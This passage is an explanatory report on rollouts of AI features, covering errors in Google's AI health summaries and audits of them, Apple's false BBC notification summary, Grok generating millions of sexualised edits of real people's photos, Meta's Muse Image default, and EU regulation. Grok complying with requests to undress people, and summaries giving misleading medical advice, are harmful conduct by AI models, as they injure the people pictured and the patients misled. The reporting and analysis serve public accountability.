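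Someone who believed a wrong answer about their disease would have no reason to complain. If the disease later got worse, they might never connect it with a search they had made months before. Users may report almost none of these errors, in which case hundreds of millions of users would detect no more of them than a few thousand would. Charities noticed the errors because they already knew the correct answers.

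The other examples in the report are similar. One summary advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, although many of them need such foods to keep up their weight for treatment. Another described secondary progressive multiple sclerosis as a stage that follows the primary progressive form, although they are separate diagnoses. The MS Society, a charity for people with the disease, found the error "only by chance". The summary became correct after the charity published a page answering the question. It said that charities cannot keep looking for Google's mistakes. Searches such as "I'm being spied on" produced summaries that took the idea seriously, which could strengthen the delusions of someone with psychosis.

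It is harder to say how often such errors occur. In a survey described by British Liver Trust (2026), 49% of the Patient Information Forum's members had seen inaccuracies about their subject in AI Overviews. Nearly one in ten had evidence that the summaries had affected people who use their services, according to the Patient Information Forum. The survey counted organisations that had seen at least one error, so it doesn't measure the share of summaries that contain one. Worried organisations may also have been more likely to reply.

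### From the charities' report to the removal

The charities wrote their report in May 2025 and presented it to Google that July, according to Patient Information Forum's *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*. In January 2026, about 20 months after the US launch, the Guardian published an investigation that covered the liver tests. Google removed the summaries for two of the searches within days.

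If the July report was sufficient evidence, the response delay for this fault was about six months, and publicity then ended the delay almost immediately. Nobody outside Google knows whether the staff who could have acted had read the report. Google does not comment on individual removals, so it has not explained the timing.

Google also disputed that there was much to fix. It told the technology site Gizmodo (2026) that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate and was supported by high-quality websites. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the charities' criticism. A range that is correct for adult men can mislead a woman who doesn't know it was meant for men. A reviewer who only checks each sentence against a reliable source would miss this kind of omission.

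Google removed the summaries for only two wordings, which asked for the normal range for "liver blood tests" and for "liver function tests". The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries* reported that shorter versions, such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test), still produced summaries. Google said it was reviewing these. Storyboard18 tried the variations a few hours after the Guardian's report and got no summaries, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in its conversational AI Mode. At the end of January, the British Liver Trust warned that other wordings might still bring up a misleading answer.

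This makes a rollback difficult to define for a feature that writes a new answer for each search. CrowdStrike could withdraw one faulty file, but withdrawing Google's answer to one wording would not fix how the feature dealt with medical ranges, which people can ask about in thousands of ways. Switching off summaries for all health questions, as the charities had asked Google to do in the UK until it resolved the problems, would have worked, but it would also have removed every useful health summary.

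Warnings could reduce the harm while the summaries stay on. In February 2026 the Guardian reported that Google's health disclaimers did not appear when people first saw medical advice. The Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* adds that the disclaimers appeared below the summary, in smaller, lighter type, and that Google did not deny this.

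### Outside audits

Researchers can check for wrong answers without Google's records by typing in questions whose answers they already know. The AI company Oumi did this for the New York Times with 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when a version of Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, and again in February 2026, after Google moved to Gemini 3. The first two rows of the table come from The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, and the third follows from them.

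| Result | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with the correct answer | 85% | 91% |
| Correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support | 37% | 56% |
| Summaries both correct and fully supported | About 54% | About 40% |

The summaries became more accurate but harder to check. In February, readers who followed the links would have been unable to confirm more than half of the correct answers. Readers used to links that do not quite match the summary have no reason to be alarmed by a mismatch when the answer is also wrong.

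Google told the newspaper that the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The Decoder adds that the questions are unusually hard, because OpenAI kept only those that at least one AI model had got wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of each other on SimpleQA and on a corrected version that Google made. That answers the complaint about errors but not the one about untypical questions.

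The test also used AI models to judge the summaries. Oumi, which sells tools for building such models, checked its hallucination detector by hand on a small sample. The results are therefore better evidence that the summaries changed between October and February than of how often they are wrong in ordinary searches. Google may show different answers to the same search seconds apart, which weakens the comparison between the two months, but these differences should largely average out over thousands of questions.

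Some coverage extrapolated beyond what the test supports. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* multiplied the 9% error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, but not every search produces a summary. If 42% do, as Agarwal and Sen found among their participants, the estimate is about 22 million an hour. That still assumes everyday questions are as hard as the test questions. If the error rate on everyday questions were a tenth as high, there would be about 2 million wrong answers an hour, still a large number for a feature with such a low rate of policy violations.

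Oumi found the 9% error rate with a test of only 4,326 questions, which is enough to measure a rate that high to within about one percentage point. The method doesn't require a default launch, so Google could have run the same kind of test during the Search Labs trial, and may have done so. In May 2024 it said only that, in its tests, the summaries were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short extracts from web pages that it already showed above some results.

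*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two features on 1,508 questions about pregnancy and baby care, chosen from real searches on Microsoft's Bing. AI Overviews appeared for 84% of the questions and featured snippets for 33%. When both appeared on the same page, the researchers, judging by hand, found them inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. An inconsistency does not show which answer is wrong, but it gives a parent who sees both a reason to doubt at least one. Most parents would see only the AI Overview. Just 11% of AI Overviews and 7% of snippets included a medical safeguard, such as a prompt to ask a doctor.

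### The audit of September 2026

In a larger health audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September 2026, after more than two years of improvements to the summaries. The questions came from HealthBench, OpenAI's test for medical chatbots, in which doctors list the points a good answer to each question should make and the claims it should avoid. Summaries appeared for 96.4% of the questions, so any limits Google had placed on health summaries since 2024 excluded few of these questions.

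On average, the summaries earned 38% of the available points, with 54% for accuracy and 22% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points came from missing information rather than false statements. The charities had described the same fault in the liver summary. Of the summaries for 413 questions that called for an emergency referral, 95% gave suitably urgent advice and about 21 did not.

For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific claim that an answer should avoid because it was inaccurate or potentially harmful. One example was the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Such claims appeared in 22% of the summaries for these questions. In a general check for factual errors, 93% of the summaries covered passed, but 28% of those that passed still made a claim the doctors had warned against.

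If the rate were one in 7 million, an audit of this size would probably find no violations. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Google's is from 2024 and covers everyday searches, while HealthBench questions are long and difficult and the doctors' lists include claims that are wrong but not dangerous. However, Google's definition of a violation includes potentially harmful information. Either the doctors' standard is far stricter than Google's or Google's method misses most violations that only a doctor would notice, and probably both are true.

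The links did little to help readers judge an answer. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the linked pages supported 57% of the statements that had a link, and a fifth of all statements were factual claims without one. Summaries with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the others. Nearly 18% of the summaries for high-risk questions had no links, compared with about 6% for low-risk questions, although this gap was smaller for short questions.

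The audit has limits. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, graded the summaries, though it agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The scoring was designed for somewhat longer answers, which partly explains the low marks for completeness. The researchers did not grade Google's ordinary results in the same way, so the audit does not show whether people would have learned more from them. The ordinary results included more government and academic sources than the summaries cited, but the two sets of pages differed little in quality.

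### What users and publishers can control

By June 2026 AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had more than one billion, according to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. People who do not want the summaries still have few options. Axios wrote in May 2024 that users could turn them off, "at least for now", but Hu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that users had no control over how the summaries appear. The Patient Information Forum reports that the cancer charity The Eve Appeal recommends adding "-AI" to the end of a search, but this has to be repeated for each search and helps only people who know about it.

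Website owners have gained more control than searchers. On 3 June 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI search features and to attribute the content it does use with clear links. Google began testing an opt-out switch the same day, starting with some UK site owners. Sites are included unless the publisher opts out. According to PPC Land, the main duties take legal effect on 3 December 2026, and Google has until March 2027 to let publishers exclude single pages as well as whole sites.

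The CMA has also required fair ranking in search, including in AI Overviews, and its guidance on that requirement gives businesses ways to raise concerns. A business that finds a false statement about itself may therefore get a hearing in the UK, but the measure was not designed for a patient who has read the wrong normal range for a test. Courts offer another route, and the Patient Information Forum notes that a German court has held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews on the grounds that they are Google's own words.

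The new switch does little to help a health charity fix bad summaries. If the British Liver Trust excluded its site, Google would still write summaries about liver tests using other pages, and the charity would lose whatever influence its own pages had on those summaries. The MS Society corrected a summary by publishing more for Google to draw on, which is possible only for a site that stays included.

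## AI image and summary features switched on for everyone

Few of the charities that found errors in Google's AI summaries had anything to gain from the summaries. Many AI features also affect people who never chose to use them. A phone may summarize a broadcaster's news incorrectly, or a stranger may use AI to alter a woman's photo. Asking users before turning a feature on does not protect these people, because only the users are asked.

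A trial of an image tool with 5,000 volunteers can harm more than 5,000 people, because volunteers can make pictures of people outside the trial. If each volunteer made two pictures of other people a day, the trial would produce 300,000 pictures in a month, and the people in them might not know the pictures exist.

### Apple's false BBC headline

Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for Apple's phones, tablets and computers. One of them summarizes groups of notifications in a line or two. Apple Intelligence reached the UK on 11 December 2024. It was opt-in at the time, and owners of recent iPhones had to request it in their settings.

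Two days later the BBC complained to Apple about a summary of its news alerts, which falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the American health insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this. The same summary described two other BBC stories correctly, which probably made the false one more believable. The summary appeared beside the BBC's icon, so a reader who later learned the truth could reasonably have blamed the BBC.

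Phone owners had agreed to the summaries and could switch them off for any app, but the BBC had not agreed to them, and publishers had no setting for keeping their alerts out. Opt-in limited how many people saw the false headline. The fault still came to light quickly, perhaps because the real alerts were still on the phone and anyone who opened the stack could compare them with the summary.

Apple was much slower to respond. In the United States, a November summary of New York Times alerts had already misreported an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as his arrest. In early January, another summary of BBC alerts reported, before the final had been played, that the darts player Luke Littler had won the world championship. Apple said on 6 January that it would make clearer which notifications were summaries. It paused summaries for news and entertainment apps in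 a test version of its software on 16 January and for most users on 27 January, 45 days after the BBC's complaint.

The update that paused news summaries also turned on the rest of Apple Intelligence by default on compatible devices. News summaries returned in September 2025 with the next major version of the iPhone's software. Users now choose which kinds of app to summarise, and Apple warns them that a summary may change the meaning of a headline. Both measures help readers, but publishers still cannot opt out of having their headlines summarised.

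### Grok's paid mode and the button that followed

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "spicy mode" that could make adult images, including full nudity, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. At first only paying subscribers could use the mode, so it was a limited release to people who had chosen it.

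Almost immediately, a reporter at The Verge found that the mode produced topless videos of the singer Taylor Swift from a prompt that had not asked for nudity. Consumer groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked US authorities to investigate. The small release had exposed the fault while relatively few people had the tool, as supporters of small releases hope. But xAI kept the mode and made image editing easier to reach over the following months.

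Grok also has a public account on X that replies to people who mention it in a post. AI Forensics found that requests for this account to undress people in photos escalated throughout December. Late that month, X added an "edit image" button, which let people alter other users' pictures without asking them. Fortune (2026) reported that Grok then began fulfilling a large number of requests to modify other people's images.

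On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before he shared it and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, a fourteenfold increase. A quiet trial could not have predicted that increase, because people got the idea from the publicity.

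A trial could still have shown what people wanted the tool for. For *Grok Unleashed*, the first AI Forensics report on the affair, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 of the account's images from 25 December to 1 January without filtering them by content. Of these, 53% showed someone in underwear, a bikini or similarly little clothing. At that rate, an employee who looked at ten random images would almost certainly have seen one. To learn whether it concerned a real person, the employee would have had to read the request, which xAI had.

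### How many images Grok made

Two groups used AI models to classify the images and estimate how many were sexualised. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit that studies online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days starting on 29 December. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the CCDH classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, and 101 of those as likely to show children. Applied to the 4.6 million images that Grok made on X in that period, these rates give about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

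The New York Times estimated a lower figure. Conger and colleagues analysed 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, using one model to find images of women and another to judge whether these were sexual. Staff then checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the images were sexual images of women, which means at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images in nine days.

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The newspaper counted only images of women and meant its figure to be conservative, while the CCDH also counted men and children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH's definition covered any photorealistic picture of a person in swimwear or a sexual pose. A harmless beach photo might have counted.

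Sampling error hardly affects the CCDH's total, but it matters more for the images of children, because the sample contained only 101 of them. Sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Deciding who looks like a child adds a larger uncertainty. Bouchaud checked by hand the images in which a model had judged somebody to be 18 or younger, and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, the 4.6 million images made in less than two weeks would include about 7,000 of this kind, a third of the CCDH's estimate. Bouchaud's sample came mostly from the days before the surge, and the definitions differ, so both figures could be roughly right.

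Neither total is a count of victims. One person may appear in many images, and the CCDH did not look at the requests, so its figure includes invented people and users who asked for pictures of themselves. Bouchaud gives some idea of how often the request came from somebody else. About 95% of posts mentioning Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies the person calling on Grok had not written the original post. Many of these people were asking Grok a question, so the share could be different for image requests alone. But in several examples, a teenager posted a picture of herself with a harmless request, and men replied asking Grok to sexualise it.

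Grok's replies were public, which made the abuse worse for the people pictured but also let outsiders count it. Neither estimate covers images that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website.

### What X restricted, and what stayed available

X cut back the feature in two steps. Sources differ by a day on both dates, probably because of time zones.

| Date | New restriction | What people could still do |
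|---|---|---|
| 9 January 2026 | Only paying users could make or edit images through Grok on X | Paying users could still make the same images, and Grok's app and website had no new limit |
| 14 January 2026 | Nobody could use Grok on X to edit photos of real people into revealing clothing | Grok's app and website still made sexual images |

Conger and colleagues report that the first restriction substantially cut the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified accounts, which mostly belong to subscribers, had made 22% of the images before the change and practically all of them afterwards. If subscribers had carried on as before, the total would have fallen by 78%. The restriction did not distinguish abuse from ordinary use. People now had to choose and pay for image editing on X, but the women in the photos had no more say than before.

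The second restriction applied to the images themselves. By 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%, so X had probably begun filtering requests shortly before it announced the change. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked altered photos worldwide, but blocked newly generated images of real people in revealing clothing only where they were illegal.

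On Grok's own website and app, AI Forensics found far more explicit material than on X. Most of the 2,000 user conversations it analysed contained nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving political figures or people who might be minors. Users could still make sexualised images of real people on 20 January. Months later, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that such material was still there. Some of it depicted Ashley St. Clair, who is the mother of one of Musk's children and had sued xAI in January.

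By the newspaper's lower estimate, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. The first 5,000 would have been more than enough to establish the problem. If X had acted on 2 January, when French authorities opened an investigation, instead of a week later, it could have prevented about 1.4 million images.

### Muse Image and the public Instagram account

Meta launched Muse Image on 7 July 2026, six months after the Grok affair. A user could put someone in a picture by typing the name of that person's public Instagram account into the Meta AI chatbot. Android Authority's *Got a public Instagram account?* (2026) reported two new switches in Instagram's settings, one for posts and one for reels (short videos), which people had to turn off to keep their content out.

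"Opt-in" could therefore refer to the person making the picture, who had opted in by opening the chatbot and typing a request, or to the person in the picture, who was included by default and could leave only after learning about the switch. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* quotes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA as saying that anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" was unacceptable. The union meant consent from the person whose images Meta was using. The actor Hannah Einbinder also complained that the feature had come on automatically, and urged people to turn it off.

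The account holder controlled the setting, even for photos of other people. If someone without an Instagram account appeared in a friend's public holiday pictures, only the friend could change it. Meta limited the tool to adults' accounts, but the pictures on those accounts may include children.

Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* describes another system, in its Meta AI and Vibes apps, in which people upload photos of themselves and friends ask permission to use them. Some mutual friends may already have permission, depending on their settings, so this isn't a strict opt-in either, but the process starts with the person pictured. Such a system would produce fewer images of other people, which may be why Meta chose a different system for the launch.

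Instagram did not notify the people whose photos the tool used. If one in 50 of them saw the picture and half of those complained, 1% of harmful pictures would be reported, and it would take about 500 of them to produce five complaints. But on X, the altered photo usually appeared in the replies to the woman's own post, where she was likely to see it.

Reporters and campaigners objected to the default setting itself, which they could read in the app a day after the launch, without waiting for 500 harmful pictures to appear. As with Recall, the fault was in the design, so one careful reader could find it. There is no public count of how many pictures people made by tagging accounts, or of how many were abusive.

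On 10 July Alexandr Wang, who runs the Meta division that built the model, told Axios that the company was receiving a lot of feedback and being thoughtful about its next steps. That afternoon Meta withdrew the tagging function, a little under 77 hours after announcing it, but kept Muse Image available. In *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had wanted to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark".

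### Pictures that outlast the feature

Withdrawing the function stopped people from making new pictures by tagging an account, but it did not remove existing ones. Turning off the setting had never removed them, and Android Authority noted that making an account private did not either. Meta's notice of the withdrawal did not mention existing pictures. CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary published almost three weeks after the withdrawal, still described uncertainty about whether Meta would keep or delete them.

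Deleting Meta's own copies would solve only part of the problem, since the company had promoted Muse Image as a way to make pictures that people could download and share anywhere. Meta also introduced a watermark called Content Seal and an online tool that detects it. People can use the tool to check whether Meta's AI made a suspicious picture of them, but only after they have found the picture. Muse Image still accepts uploaded photos, so a user could presumably save a stranger's photo and upload it, though Meta's built-in protections would still apply.

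There is better evidence of how long Grok's pictures lasted. On 15 January, the day after X's second restriction, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample (29%) were still accessible on X. Scaled up in the same way as the original estimate, that would be nearly 7,000 images. Engadget also reported that images stayed online at their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts containing them. Any count X kept of removed posts would therefore overstate how much it had taken down.

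Switching the feature off ends the response delay for an error in an email summary, but people can still be exposed to a generated image as long as anyone has a copy and shows it to others. A company can reduce this harm by limiting downloads at first, recording which account each image came from, or telling people when someone makes an image of them. These measures have to be in place before the launch, because afterwards the company may be unable to find the images or the people in them.

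### Why Meta acted within days and X took weeks

The interval between a clear public warning and the first real cut-back was shortest for Muse Image.

| Feature | Warning | Response | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Image tagging | 8 July 2026, press reports about the default | 10 July, function withdrawn | 2 days |
| Grok image editing on X | 2 January 2026, French investigation | 9 January, paying users only; 14 January, wider block | 7 and 12 days |
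| Apple's news summaries | 13 December 2024, BBC complaint | 27 January 2025, pause reached most users | 45 days |

The figures depend on the starting point. Lawfare, a US website on law and security, says xAI put guardrails in place two weeks after the controversy began. Counted from The Verge's report in August, the delay would be five months.

Neither the seriousness of the harm nor the pressure on the company explains why Meta was quicker than X. Grok's images were far worse than anything critics documented from Muse Image, and X faced governments, while Meta mostly faced a union, a talent agency and campaigners. By 14 January, Britain's communications regulator and California's attorney general had begun investigations, Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and the European Commission, which later investigated X, had ordered the company to preserve its documents.

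How much each company stood to lose is a better explanation. Meta could drop one function and keep its new model, which it planned to offer advertisers within weeks. A fight with Hollywood would not have helped it sell them an image tool. X may have had more to lose. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, said a four-day surge had produced the highest engagement in the network's history. Bier did not mention the images, and other news could have contributed. But managers who saw those numbers would have had a reason to hesitate, because a rollout judged by engagement would have looked successful even while it was doing the most harm.

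Musk treated the abuse as the fault of individual users. He said on 3 January that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone uploading it. On that view, X could punish users one at a time and leave the tool on. Musk also complained of censorship as regulators stepped in. When people objected to particular images, X kept adjusting its filters. Meta's critics objected to the default itself, which Meta could address only by asking people first or withdrawing the function.

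Meta also had the example of Grok to learn from. With only two cases, nobody can say how much each of these differences mattered. It probably also mattered whether the people in the pictures had anyone to speak for them. Some of those targeted through Grok were well known, but Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in only 6% of the images. Most of the others were probably ordinary users and minor influencers, who had no agency or union to complain for them.

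## What European regulators require before a wide launch

In the cases so far, the companies decided for themselves how to release a feature. In the European Union (EU), the *Digital Services Act* (2022) also requires the largest platforms to examine the risks of some features before launching them. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces this requirement.

### The duty to assess risks first

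The strictest parts of the Digital Services Act apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and Google Search. Article 34 requires their operators to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from the design or use of their services. These include the spread of illegal content and harm to people's health, privacy or access to varied news media. Operators must do this assessment every year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

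Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Article 42 requires them to send each risk assessment to the Commission once it is complete, and to publish it within three months of receiving their yearly independent audit report. The Commission should therefore have an assessment of a risky new function around the time of its launch, while the public may wait a year or more.

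The act does not require an opt-in phase, a staged rollout or a holdout group, though Article 35 lists testing algorithms as one possible measure. The Commission does not approve launches, so a platform could submit its assessment and switch the function on for everyone the same day. The act also does not define "critical impact", so the company is the first to judge whether a feature needs an assessment.

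There is a good reason to let companies choose how they launch, since no single method suits every fault. Releasing the update to a small group of computers first would have caught CrowdStrike's bad file, but asking users to opt in would not have protected the women whose photos other people altered with Grok. The drawback is that a company can write its assessment without having tried the feature on anyone.

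Many features also fall outside the duty. An email app would probably not count as a platform, however many people used its summaries, because it does not spread content to the public.

### TikTok Lite in France and Spain

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain. Its rewards programme, which was meant for adults, let users earn points for tasks such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers (Lacourt, 2024, *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*).

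On 17 April the Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment for TikTok Lite Rewards. It extended the deadline, but TikTok still did not provide the document. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings and warned that it intended to suspend the programme, and by 24 April TikTok had suspended it voluntarily. TikTok promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that got around the withdrawal, and on 5 August the Commission made these promises binding. It was the first case closed under the act, 105 days after it opened, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024).

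The programme stopped a week after the first request. The Commission could act so quickly because it only had to show that an assessment was missing, not that anyone had been harmed. It could presumably have acted as quickly after an EU-wide launch, but because the programme started in two countries, people in the other 25 member states never had it. Still, France and Spain have about a quarter of the EU's population, so this first stage was much wider than the 1% of users that many software companies start with.

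Nobody found out whether the rewards were addictive, because such a habit could take months to form and the programme ran for only a few weeks. The Commission may have prevented a harm that no short trial would have detected, or ended a harmless scheme that some people liked.

### Grok and the missing assessment

The Commission opened a similar case against X on 26 January 2026, after Grok had flooded it with sexualised images of real people. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the main questions are whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok's functions into its service, and whether it sent the Commission a special report on those functions before launch.

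X had restricted the image tool 12 days earlier. The duty to assess the tool before launch had therefore not prevented the harm, and the Commission still had to determine whether X had breached that duty.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Vergnolle concluded from the legal and technical links between X and Grok that Grok was either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. One of the reports classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

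A yearly report could easily have missed the "edit image" button, which X added in late December 2025. The separate duty to assess new functions exists for such cases, but it relies on the company to recognise that a button is important enough to assess. Grok's "spicy mode" had already given X months of warning.

By 3 December 2026 the case had been open for more than ten months, almost three times as long as the TikTok Lite case took, and was still undecided. TikTok settled its case by giving up a programme it had just launched in two countries. X has not settled, so the Commission has to prove a breach. Vergnolle argues that if the Commission cannot enforce the act over child abuse images, it will struggle with harms that are less clearly illegal.

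A new rule may make such cases simpler. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has also covered systems not intended for this purpose, if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Providers therefore have to consider misuse before launch.

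### How regulators test a feed

A company can also file its reports on time and still measure the wrong thing. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its "For You" feed, a stream of videos chosen for each user. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more people interact with one kind of video, the more of it they get, so someone who watches videos about sadness or body image can end up in a "rabbit hole" of them. TikTok can still challenge the findings.

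TikTok had identified this risk itself. Its main safeguard, dispersion, avoids showing a series of similar videos on themes that TikTok's rules allow but that may do harm through repetition. In its 2025 report, TikTok rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as medium, based partly on how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that those removals are not evidence about dispersion, which deals only with videos that TikTok leaves up. TikTok also counted how many people used its other tools, but did not measure whether the tools helped them.

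The Commission therefore tested TikTok's feed directly. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They concluded that dispersion did not work, that refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and that pressing "not interested" eventually stopped working. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. A regulator can apparently test a feed by looking at what it shows people, much as researchers tested Google's AI summaries by typing in questions. Officials keep their methods secret so that platforms cannot prepare for the tests, but this also prevents outsiders from checking the results.

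Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to explain how they design and test their algorithms when regulators ask. The Commission could therefore obtain the results of A/B tests and holdouts, even if the company never publishes them. For harms dispersed across many users, the most useful evidence would be a comparison between users who have the feature and users who do not.

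Other cases suggest that the Commission now examines what an assessment contains as well as whether one exists. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) describes the Commission's case against the shopping site Temu, which it fined €200 million. Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service. In December 2026, the European Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements, yet the risk stayed largely the same through its first four annual reports.

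### Trials with consent under the AI Act

The EU AI Act sets rules for running a trial, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit decisions or medical devices. Article 60 lets a company test such a system on real people before selling it. The company must write a plan that covers who will take part, where and for how long, and a national authority must approve it. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules that out. A test can last up to six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more.

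Participants must also agree to take part beforehand. Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires the company to tell them the purpose of the test, how long they will be involved, what inconvenience it may cause and what rights they have.

Requiring consent brings back selection bias, because a random comparison among the people who agree gives a fair estimate of the system's effect on them but not on the people who refuse. The time limit is less of a problem, because six to 12 months is long enough for many slow effects to appear.

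Article 72 requires providers to keep collecting and analysing data on how a system performs after it goes on sale. This is better than waiting for complaints, but the article does not require providers to compare the results with a group that doesn't have the system. A provider could follow it carefully and still miss a small increase that the system causes in an already common problem.

The omnibus law also delayed some of the dates on which these rules apply.

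| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Testing in real-world conditions with consent (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

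The duty to monitor systems after sale still seems to apply from the general date of 2 August 2026. It will probably have little effect until December 2027, when the rules that define which systems are high-risk start to apply. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027.

Systems already on the market when the requirements start are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This gives companies a reason to launch before the requirements start, possibly with less testing. Few AI features stay unchanged for long, so the exemption may not last.

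Most of the features that went wrong in the earlier cases, such as notification summaries and chatbots, are not obviously high-risk under the AI Act. Under the omnibus law, authorities should look first at the Digital Services Act risk assessment when AI is built into a very large platform or search engine. An AI summary in Google Search therefore comes under the Digital Services Act, which leaves the method of launch to the company.

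### Whole countries as test groups

A company that releases a feature in stages has to choose who gets it first. In October 2017 Facebook began a trial in Bolivia, Cambodia, Guatemala, Serbia, Slovakia and Sri Lanka. It moved posts by publishers and other organisations from the main newsfeed to a separate one called Explore, leaving only posts from friends and family and advertisements. Nobody in these countries had volunteered, and publishers had little warning.

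Filip Struhárik, a Slovak journalist, found that after the change the 60 largest media pages in Slovakia were getting about a quarter of their previous likes, comments and shares. Stevan Dojčinović, editor of the Serbian investigative site KRIK, objected in the New York Times that Facebook was treating fragile democracies as a laboratory. Small independent outlets depended on Facebook to reach readers and could not easily afford to put their posts back in the main feed.

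Facebook ended the trial on 1 March 2018. It said that people had been less satisfied with what they saw and that two feeds had not helped them connect with friends and family. It also acknowledged complaints that the trial had made important information harder to find and that it had not explained the trial clearly.

A worldwide launch would have been far worse. The six countries had about 1% of the world's population, and the trial led Facebook to drop the idea before it could harm publishers elsewhere in the same way. Testing in whole countries also made the harm visible. If Facebook had given the new feed to a random 1% of users around the world, a publisher that lost three-quarters of its interactions with those users would have seen its total interactions fall by less than 1%. Nobody would have noticed, and Facebook might have launched the feed because of its other results.

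The same design puts the whole loss on a few publishers, who gain nothing from the trial if it fails. Facebook could have reduced the unfairness by warning them, starting with one country, and stopping if readership fell past a set limit. It could also have chosen places where publishers and regulators had more power to object, since only one of the six countries, Slovakia, was in the EU.

If Facebook repeated the trial today, it would probably have to assess the risk to Slovak media first, because the Digital Services Act lists media diversity among the rights that such an assessment must cover. The act would not protect publishers in Bolivia or Cambodia. Strict rules in one region may encourage companies to run their early trials elsewhere.

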